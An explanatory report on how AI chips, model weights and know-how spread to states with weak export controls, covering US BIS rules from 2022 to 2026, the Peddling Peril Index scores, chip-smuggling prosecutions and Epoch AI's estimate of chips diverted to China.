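# How AI chips, models and know-how spread to states with weak export controls

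## What is being spread, and what makes a state's export controls weak?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs specialised chips, trained models, and people who know how to build and run them. All of these are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, the chips that train a translation service can also train software that identifies targets in drone footage. Governments limit the spread of dual-use technology with export controls, which are laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to a foreign person. The United States, home to the leading designers of AI chips, has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. Its companies sell the same chips to much of the rest of the world, and some of the countries that buy them do little to control their re-export.

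Recipient states raise two concerns that public debate often conflates. One is onward leakage, where chips, models or skills that reach Malaysia or Kazakhstan travel on to China or Russia. The other is what the recipient does with the technology itself. *The Militarization of Technology* (2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws a similar distinction between diversion, where an item reaches an unauthorised user, and misuse, where the user violates human rights or the laws of war with it. A recipient's own use is a broader category than misuse, since an army can use AI lawfully and still alarm neighbouring states. A state can also raise one concern without the other. For example, a government with an excellent customs service may use facial recognition against dissidents. A country with no export law may have no military use for the servers passing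 through its port.

China is both a restricted destination, meaning a state to which the supplier refuses the most advanced chips or requires a licence for them, and a supplier of its own chips and models. It is not one of the recipient states with weak controls, since it has a large export control system and uses it forcefully. According to SIPRI, it has restricted critical minerals since 2023 in response to American technology controls and tariffs. The American restriction also applies to Chinese companies outside China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur is a restricted buyer too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports guidance to this effect from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US dual-use controls.

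### Chips, weights and know-how

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, is the usual standard of comparison. Developers train a model by running data through thousands of such chips for weeks or months, which produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model. The rest is mostly know-how, such as how to keep ten thousand chips working together, which data to leave out, and what to try when a training run goes wrong. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down.

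Only a handful of factories can make a leading chip, so a country that obtains a thousand of these chips can't copy them to get more. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly at almost no cost, without removing the original. Know-how can also be copied, but slowly, because one engineer has to teach another.

Chips, models and know-how cross borders in different ways. Servers are heavy and expensive and need a customs declaration, though a smuggler can relabel them. Model weights cross as network traffic, which customs officers don't see, and SIPRI lists electronic transfer among the persistent problems in enforcing any export control. Know-how crosses when engineers travel, and inspecting their luggage doesn't reveal it.

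Chips, model weights and know-how are all hard to take back once they have spread. An inspector may find chips, because they sit in buildings that draw a lot of electricity, and chips also age. Nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded, or make an engineer forget what they have learned. Remote access, where a customer rents chips over a network without owning or importing them, is easier to withdraw because the operator can cut the customer off the same day.

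Chips, models and know-how are each of little use alone. Chips need power, cooling, software and staff. The weights of a large model need a server full of chips to run at a useful speed, and a gifted engineer can do little without chips. Regulators concentrate on hardware largely because it is the only one of the three they can count, and because the other two lose much of their value without it.

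Counting needs a unit. The American one is total processing performance (TPP), which belongs to the control-list entry for AI chips that BIS rewrote in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add the result to a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and TPP is summed over all the processing units on the chip. An H100 peaks at roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations, so the TPP is the same. Under the regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile, the exporter adds up the TPP of every chip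 in a shipment.

An H100-equivalent (H100e) figure measures the same kind of quantity by the number of H100s that would supply it. One BIS threshold from November 2026 is 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The division above gives 759. Both measures cover arithmetic but not memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but runs large models noticeably more quickly because it has more and faster memory, so two stocks of chips with the same H100e figure may perform differently.

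### How a control works

Suppose an American server maker receives an order from a data-centre company in Malaysia. It first looks for its product on the control list, where advanced AI chips are entry 3A090 and computers containing them are 4A090. The entry and the destination together determine whether the sale needs a licence. This sale now needs one because BIS added the requirement for Malaysia in November 2026, with an exception for certain US-related parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

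The seller must then find out who the customer is. It checks names against the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that can't receive controlled exports without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. It may also ask for an end-use statement, a legal declaration of where the goods will end up and what they will be used for. An inspector can later use that statement to ask to see the machines.

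Export conditions still apply after the sale. If the Malaysian company wants to re-export the servers (send them to a third country), it may need American permission again. A change of use can now also require new permission. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can require a new authorisation if the operator starts renting enough of their computing power to companies headquartered in China.

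Lists always have gaps, so most developed systems add a catch-all control, which lets a government stop an unlisted item because of who will use it or for what. For example, a government could stop ordinary network equipment bound for a missile laboratory. A transit control covers goods that only change ships in a port or free zone (transshipment) and never formally enter the country. Without a transit control, customs officers may have no legal ground to open a suspicious container.

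Controls also depend on enforcement, where the supplier's power is limited. BIS can fine companies that need American business or cut them off from American goods, but inspecting a warehouse in Penang requires Malaysian officers, or at least Malaysian consent.

### Why US rules apply to chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of its advanced ones made in Taiwan. A chip can go from there to Malaysia and on to China without entering the United States, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over it throughout.

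According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, US jurisdiction covers items of American origin, items exported from the United States, and foreign-made items with enough American content, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for sanctioned destinations. It also covers certain foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of American technology or production equipment. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* gives the legal definition of a direct product as the immediate product that results directly from using the technology or software. The direct product rule is what brings a Taiwanese-made chip under US jurisdiction. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the chip need not contain any American parts, because an American design, American design software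 or American-designed factory equipment is enough. Almost every leading chip factory uses at least one of these.

The direct product rule can apply to ordinary goods. Between 2020 and 2024, the German company Bosch sold Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million worth of sensors and car software, produced outside the United States, without the licence the rule required. Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

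A recipient state does not have to accept American export rules. Malaysian customs officers, for example, apply Malaysian law, and a sale to China that breaks American rules may not break any Malaysian law.

### What states have agreed among themselves

Shared rules would narrow that gap, and for weapons they exist. SIPRI describes four groups of supplier states that agree on what to control:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) deals with nuclear equipment, materials and technology.
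- The Australia Group (1985) deals with items that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, with related dual-use items.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, and is the natural home for any common rule on AI chips.

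The multilateral export control regimes are all informal and work by consensus, and many non-members copy their lists. Russia belongs to every one except the Australia Group and has been vetoing new list items. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group; its applications to the others stalled because members doubted its record on proliferation. American restrictions on semiconductors often go beyond the agreed lists, so a country can copy the whole Wassenaar list and still control less than the United States does. The American chip rules also single out China and a few other countries, while the regimes' controls are neutral between countries, so a government may support the regimes without wanting to adopt the American rules.

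UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to maintain effective controls on export, transit and transshipment, but only against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means to deliver them. The Council passed it in 2004, after the exposure of a nuclear smuggling network run from Pakistan. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, judge that states still under-implement it and its follow-on resolutions. Even full compliance would do little about the spread of AI, because the resolution doesn't cover a chip for training language models unless somebody wants it for one of those weapons.

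### Several ways to be weak

A state may have no relevant law. Albright and colleagues read the export legislation of 200 countries and territories and found that 76 had comprehensive coverage of nuclear and dual-use goods, while 55 had at most rules on small arms or radioactive material.

A good export control law may also leave out AI. If it was written with centrifuges in mind, it may not list AI chips, and even fewer laws list model weights. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS never enforced that rule and removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. A recipient state with no specific control on model weights is therefore no further behind than the United States.

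A lack of transit controls matters most in trading hubs, where much of the cargo is bound for other countries. A state with an impressive statute may still inspect too little because it lacks the staff and routines. Thailand, Panama and Kenya had all recently passed comprehensive laws, but the index team could not find the licensing process that should go with them.

A state may also lack the will to enforce its export controls, and enforcement can fall far short of what the law provides. China scores 197 out of 200 for legislation but only 58 out of 400 for enforcement. Russia scores 188 for legislation and minus 105 for enforcement, because the index deducts points for bad conduct. Lack of will is the hardest weakness to judge from outside, since there will be no record of prosecutions whether a government cannot prosecute or prefers not to. With AI chips, officials may also be able and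 honest but not regard a sale to China as an offence.

### What the Peddling Peril Index measures, and what it misses

The index is the only comprehensive public attempt to score states' export controls. Its publisher, the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, works mainly on nuclear proliferation. The 2023/2024 edition uses 104 indicators and data from 2022 and 2023. A country can earn up to 1,300 points: 100 for joining treaties and regimes, 200 for legislation, 200 for the ability to monitor trade, 400 for stopping the financing of weapons purchases, and 400 for enforcement. France came top with 1,083 and North Korea last with minus 188. The average was 579.

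| Jurisdiction | Rank | Total (1,300) | Treaties (100) | Legislation (200) | Monitoring (200) | Financing (400) | Enforcement (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 1,041 | 70 | 192 | 166 | 265 | 348 |
| United Arab Emirates | 36 | 898 | 59 | 200 | 166 | 163 | 312 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 881 | 43 | 198 | 145 | 190 | 305 |
| Kazakhstan | 43 | 842 | 84 | 196 | 116 | 129 | 317 |
| Turkey | 60 | 738 | 96 | 188 | 150 | 117 | 188 |
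| Vietnam | 146 | 394 | 63 | 90 | 110 | 23 | 109 |

Of these six, only Vietnam looks weak overall. Turkey has the laws but scored fewer than half the points for enforcement, and Singapore ranked above Germany and Japan. Yet in November 2026 BIS identified Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as posing an unacceptable risk of advanced chips being diverted, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). These five countries rank from 5th to 90th in the index.

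Both assessments can be right, because they concern different trades. The index team tested laws against the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, which were not written for AI chips. The UAE's perfect mark for legislation includes extra credit for a nuclear agreement in which it gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing. The index gives little weight to software and expertise, since control of intangible transfers is a single indicator worth 10 of the 130 raw points for legislation, or about 15 of the final 1,300. Albright and colleagues wanted to compare how well countries protect weapons-related knowledge but could not get the data, so they used a general score on intellectual property instead.

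The index does not capture rented computing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. A country could therefore host thousands of chips for Chinese customers and still have a clean customs record. Volume also matters, because a competent customs service that handles many chips may lose more of them than a poor one that handles almost none. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips, and links this to data centres serving China.

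A low total score such as Vietnam's is still a warning, because officials who struggle to control centrifuge parts will probably struggle with servers. A high score is weaker evidence about whether AI technology will leak, and it is no evidence of how the country itself uses that technology, because the index covers only what a country lets out. A government could score well while using every imported chip for its army.

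## Which AI chips can these states buy lawfully?

Most states with weak export controls can buy advanced AI chips without a US licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which sellers now generally need a licence to ship these chips, up from about 40 before November 2026. The 45 do not include India, Turkey, or most of Africa and Latin America. The five additions are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The change is more important than it looks from the count, because four of the five are large chip importers.

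### From the designer to the data centre

An AI chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it and pays a foundry (a contract chip factory), usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make it. A server builder such as Dell or Foxconn then fits several chips, often eight, into each machine. The biggest data-centre operators buy directly from the builder. Smaller ones tend to buy through a distributor, which holds stock for a whole region, and a local reseller, which installs the machines.

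US law treats each handover as a separate transaction. Suppose a Taiwanese builder ships servers to a distributor in Singapore, the distributor sells them to a Singaporean reseller, and the reseller sells them to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The shipment to Singapore is a re-export, the sale inside Singapore is an "in-country transfer", and the shipment to Johor is another re-export. In the summer of 2026, BIS would not have required a licence for any of these steps unless one of the parties was Chinese-owned or on the Entity List. Now every step needs one, though a single licence can name several parties. The rules cover the Taiwanese-built servers because, as National Law Review points out, a controlled chip stays under US jurisdiction inside a foreign board or server.

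The rules are looser for factories than for data centres. BIS kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which in some circumstances allows a server plant in Malaysia or Thailand to receive chips without a licence.

The rules also restrict chips that a state designs itself and orders from Taiwan. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip without evidence to the contrary. The November 2026 rule removed two ways of rebutting that presumption for designers in the five newly licensed countries, among others. A Malaysian start-up would now generally need BIS to approve or authorise it as a designer first. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption even for chip designers in Israel, unless they already have approval.

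### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule covered China, including Hong Kong but not at first Macau, which BIS treats as a separate destination, according to its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule*. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of the TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast at arithmetic as the original chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy the originals.

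BIS closed both loopholes in October 2023. It dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls (an H100 has more than three times that). It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon, to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many more places. Sellers now needed a licence for most countries in three of BIS's country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia). This added much of Central Asia and the Middle East. Sellers also needed a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company was located. The country requirement did not cover Singapore,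 Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, India or Brazil, so an ordinary local company in any of them could still buy without a licence.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have ended that. BIS published it in the last week of the Biden administration. It made a licence the default for the whole world and then sorted countries into three tiers:

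- The first tier was the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, which could buy almost without limit.
- The second tier was most of the world, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states. Each country had a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s.
- The third tier was the D:5 countries and Macau, where BIS would normally refuse.

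The second-tier ceiling was low. The American company xAI had put 100,000 H100s into a single cluster in 2024, twice what a country such as Brazil could have bought over three years. But second-tier countries could get more chips than the ceiling allowed. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100s) didn't count towards it. A government could raise its ceiling by signing an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies from first-tier countries could apply for a general authorisation if they kept no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one second-tier country.

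Companies never had to comply with these limits. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, and two days before it BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to protests from industry and from US partners. BIS promised a replacement, which came eighteen months later.

### Eighteen months without a licence

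In the meantime, eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026), the online text of the federal regulation as of June 2026, still required a licence to send the most powerful class of chips "to or within any destination worldwide". Chips for a data centre in Singapore therefore legally needed a licence, but in practice the supplier shipped them without asking for one. This explains a small disagreement among accounts of the later rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the five countries need licences "for the first time", which is true only of licences that BIS meant to enforce.

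The retreat also created doubt about Chinese companies abroad. The 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent was still in force, but the Diffusion Rule had changed the surrounding text, and Crowell & Moring says this made the rules ambiguous. Quartz (2026) asked whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors. BIS answered the legal part of that question on 31 May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), stating that the requirement had applied since 17 November 2023. The guidance could not undo any sales that companies had already made on the understanding that no licence was needed.

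A Malaysian, Indonesian or Brazilian company with no Chinese parent could order as many chips as Nvidia would sell it, without a licence. With no licence conditions to accept, the buyer promised little about what would happen to the chips afterwards, and there was no BIS file for an inspector to consult later.

### How many chips have they bought?

Public figures on where AI chips go are poor, and the best-known one is misleading. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of sales billed to Singapore, 18 per cent of its total revenue of $130.5 billion. Shipments to Singapore were less than 2 per cent of revenue, according to the same report, because customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and take delivery elsewhere. Many readers mistook the billing figure for chips delivered to Singapore. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress,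 said that US-based customers accounted for more than 99 per cent of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore.

Two per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year is about $2.6 billion. If all of it had been spent on AI chips at around $30,000 each, Singapore would have received slightly under 90,000 chips. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because prices vary and Nvidia also sells networking equipment and gaming cards.

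Nvidia's report does not list Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, India, Brazil or any Gulf state separately. It groups them with most of Europe under "other countries", which accounted for $7.9 billion, or 6 per cent of revenue. These countries could have received more than that, because some buy through companies elsewhere. If a Malaysian data centre buys servers from a Taiwanese builder, Nvidia's sale is to the builder, and Malaysia doesn't appear in the accounts.

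Customs statistics track shipments, but the international codes put AI servers in the same categories as ordinary servers. National Law Review's top-ten import ranking gives no quantities, so we can't use it to work out how many chips each country holds.

India is a partial exception because its government publishes its own count. In 2025 it reported that private providers had made about 38,000 processors available through the national AI programme. The figure mixes several types of chip and omits chips that companies bought for their own use. Neither Nvidia's accounts nor the customs codes support a useful estimate for Brazil, or for the Gulf beyond what its state agreements cover.

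BIS should soon know much more, at least about the five newly licensed countries. Sales there now require either a licence application or, for American buyers, a monthly report giving the product, quantity, TPP and parties, but neither the applications nor the reports are public.

### The licences of November 2026

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its two main parts formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and control the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because an executive order required it. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a technical regulation.

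For ordinary sales, the important change is that exports to the five countries with a high diversion risk need a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this group after consulting colleagues. Officials decide applications case by case, considering US security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. So a Malaysian company's chances now depend partly on how well Malaysia enforces its export controls.

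According to A&O Shearman, BIS presumes refusal for most sales to D:5 countries and Macau, but presumes approval for destinations in D:1 and D:4. It reviews applications for certain weaker chips bound for China case by case, a category it widened in January 2026. Kazakhstan has long been in D:1 and Saudi Arabia in D:4. Oddly, then, a data centre in Almaty has, on paper, a better chance of getting a licence than one in Singapore, which has some of the highest-scoring export controls in the world. This is defensible because BIS is responding to where the chips go, and few have gone to Almaty. But it gives governments little reason to think that good laws alone will earn them easier access.

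BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions, a lower standing in the US control system and new licence requirements. If chips began to leak through India or Turkey, that country could therefore join the list even if its companies' purchases had not changed.

The rule's separate wording for the United Arab Emirates seems to carry over an old licence requirement on easier terms, in keeping with agreements between the US and Emirati governments. Most sales to the Emirates need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and no licence is needed if the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organisations. Holland & Knight describes the requirement as new, but BIS's own summary of the rule names only the other five countries as additions, and the Emirates had needed a licence since 2023 as a member of country group D:4. In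 July 2026 BIS eased its treatment of the Emirates and amended its country groups. Legal 500 reads the November provision as preserving that favourable position, and A&O Shearman's account agrees.

### The same order from two buyers in Malaysia

The five-country licence has a large exception for buyers that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

A hypothetical order for 125 servers with eight H200 chips each, for a new building in Johor, would total 1,000 chips, or about 15.8 million TPP. The buyer could be a Malaysian data-centre company with Malaysian owners or the local subsidiary of an American cloud company. Neither has Chinese customers.

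| Rules | Malaysian company | US cloud company's subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 rules | No licence | No licence |
| AI Diffusion Rule, as written | Exception for small orders | Exception for small orders |
| May 2025 to 18 November 2026, in practice | No licence | No licence |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence, decided case by case | No destination licence; seller reports to BIS |

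The two buyers were in the same position until November 2026. Even the Diffusion Rule, which people remember as strict, would have allowed both orders, because 15.8 million TPP is below the small-order limit.

Now the Malaysian company's supplier must apply for a licence and wait. If the servers were already on their way when BIS published the rule, the supplier can finish the delivery without a licence, but only within 30 days. The American subsidiary's supplier can ship at once, but it must report to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product and the number of chips. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the supplier must also warn the buyer in writing that renting too much of the capacity to Chinese companies would need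 BIS's permission.

The machines, building and electricity supply are the same whether the data centre's owner is American or Malaysian, and so is the Malaysian law that would apply if somebody took the servers elsewhere. But the US government can reach an American parent company through its own courts, which is presumably why BIS trusts American owners more. The exception also favours American cloud providers over local ones, because a Malaysian business that cannot wait for a licence can rent computing power from an American provider instead.

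US rules may soon become less favourable. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the US president has talked about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad, though it is unclear what policy, if any, will follow.

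## How are chips diverted through third countries, and in what numbers?

Smugglers have used a gap in US rules to divert AI chips. Until November 2026, suppliers needed a licence to export them to China but, in practice, not to Malaysia or Singapore. American prosecutors have described several diversion chains in court, and researchers have published three main estimates of how many chips smugglers have taken into China. The central estimates are in the hundreds of thousands, while trade records listing the chips by name cover only a few hundred.

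### Who does what in a diversion chain

The buyer of record is the company named on the purchase order. It has to be a business that the seller can lawfully supply, at least on paper, but it may have no use for the chips. In a Florida case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, never took part in a property deal, despite its name, and bought Nvidia chips for export to China.

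The buyer of record usually works with a broker, who knows customers in China and tells the buyer what to order. Freight companies carry the machines, often with little interest in what is inside. The goods land in a transit state before their last leg, and customs officers there see an ordinary import and then, perhaps, an ordinary export. In China, a reseller may divide the stock among several end users, which can be companies, universities or government bodies. Some end users bypass the reseller by setting up their own buyer of record, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by an American research group.

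Payment moves in the opposite direction to the chips. A Texas company that bought $53 million worth of chips had almost no assets, and prosecutors traced more than $50 million of its funds to companies and individuals with links to China. In most of the cases below, prosecutors also describe efforts to hide the goods or their destination from suppliers and inspectors.

Malaysia has no specific law against re-exporting the chips, and Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China is legal, so most of the prosecuting falls to the United States. Nearly all the public cases involve a person or company in the United States, perhaps because American investigators can reach them most easily. Supply chains that run outside the United States, such as from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian buyer and on to Shanghai, are less likely to end up in an American court, so court records probably under-represent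 them.

### Three American prosecutions

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Case | Stops on the way to China | Amount | What is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Taiwan and another place in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 | The broker has pleaded guilty. A co-founder of the company denies the charges. |
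| Operation Gatekeeper | Singapore and Malaysia | $160.8 million of chips bought or sought; about $50 million reached China | The main defendant and his company have pleaded guilty. |
| Earthmade Computer | Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million of servers | Nothing yet. Prosecutors filed charges in autumn 2026. |

In March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors charged three people: a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The two Super Micro men allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its premises in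 Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm then took them to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Company-1 is Thai and the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that most of them went to China, but doesn't give a total. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth reached China in roughly three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1's purchases contained about 80,000 chips, which works out to $31,000 of server spending per chip. At that rate, $510 million worth of servers would contain around 16,000 chips.

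The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports. His plea doesn't establish either dollar figure or bind the other two defendants. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) gives his next court date as 3 May 2027. The third man remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three.

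Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Houston, is much smaller but rests on firmer evidence. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The US attorney called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The headline figure of $160 million overstates the diversion because it covers everything Hsu bought or tried to buy from a supplier in North Carolina. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. That estimate is consistent with the 1,776 chips that Epoch AI cites from the plea agreement, at about $28,000 each.

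The claims in the Earthmade case are still allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government. The indictment describes one order of 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million, that went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The same article reports that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. At $7.6 million for 27 servers, with the usual eight chips per server, $300 million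 would buy about 8,500 chips.

By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Penalties for those convicted have varied and can be light. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of a year and a day in a Californian case in June 2026. Taiwan has also begun prosecutions. In August, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China.

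Some attempts fail. In spring 2026, prosecutors charged three other people with planning to send servers to China through a Thai company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the would-be buyers had not passed its checks and had received no chips from it.

### How Epoch AI arrives at 660,000

Court cases show that diversion happens but not how common it is. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of the total in April 2026. It covers chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025, but not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimate is in H100-equivalents because chips differ in computing power. A B200, from the next generation, Blackwell, does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100.

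Epoch separately estimated how many chips were diverted from the legitimate supply chain and how many were resold in the Chinese market. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals ought to agree.

For its diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that gave a quantity, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The twelve entries total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power. Super Micro's servers account for 141,000 H100e, and chips that seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for another 111,000. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation but has not been charged. The other ten entries total about 30,000 H100e. Hao Global's 1,776 chips are among the few on the list backed by a guilty plea.

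Epoch then lowered its count, because allegations can be wrong and some chips may not have reached China. It assumed that half to all of the Super Micro servers had reached China, and none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also applied a general reduction for inaccurate reports, with a median of 20 per cent. Finally, it scaled the result up to account for undetected diversion. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

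Epoch based its resale estimate on journalists' reports about the grey market in China, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, and between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so it divided the result by 0.82 to include the rest. For example, 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each would sell 117,000 chips, which gives a total of about 143,000 for the year. For 2025 Epoch allowed for some sellers selling far more chips during the few months when the United States had stopped Nvidia selling the H20, a weaker chip made for China. The Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in that period.

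The median resale-side estimate was 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper bound is so high because the largest plausible seller moves about sixty times as many chips as the smallest, and nobody knows how many large sellers there are.

Epoch combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing one value from each and averaging the pair, giving more weight to diversion because that estimate rests on specific cases. The median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale figure, despite that figure's smaller weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and one high draw raises a pair's average more than one low draw lowers it.

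Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the errors on the two sides are independent. They are not wholly independent, because five of the reported cases, all small, appear in both lists. Epoch also can't tell how many of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale were the Super Micro servers in the indictment. The interval may therefore be somewhat too narrow.

If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the interval, they would have made up more than half of China's.

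### How the detection rate drives the total

The most important number for estimating diversion is the share of diverted computing power that has come to public notice. Epoch's median estimate of this share is about 25 per cent, which implies about four diverted chips in total for each one in a credible allegation. Nobody has measured the share directly, so Epoch based its estimate on research into financial crime, where about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud comes to light. It expects chip diversion to be detected more often than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments.

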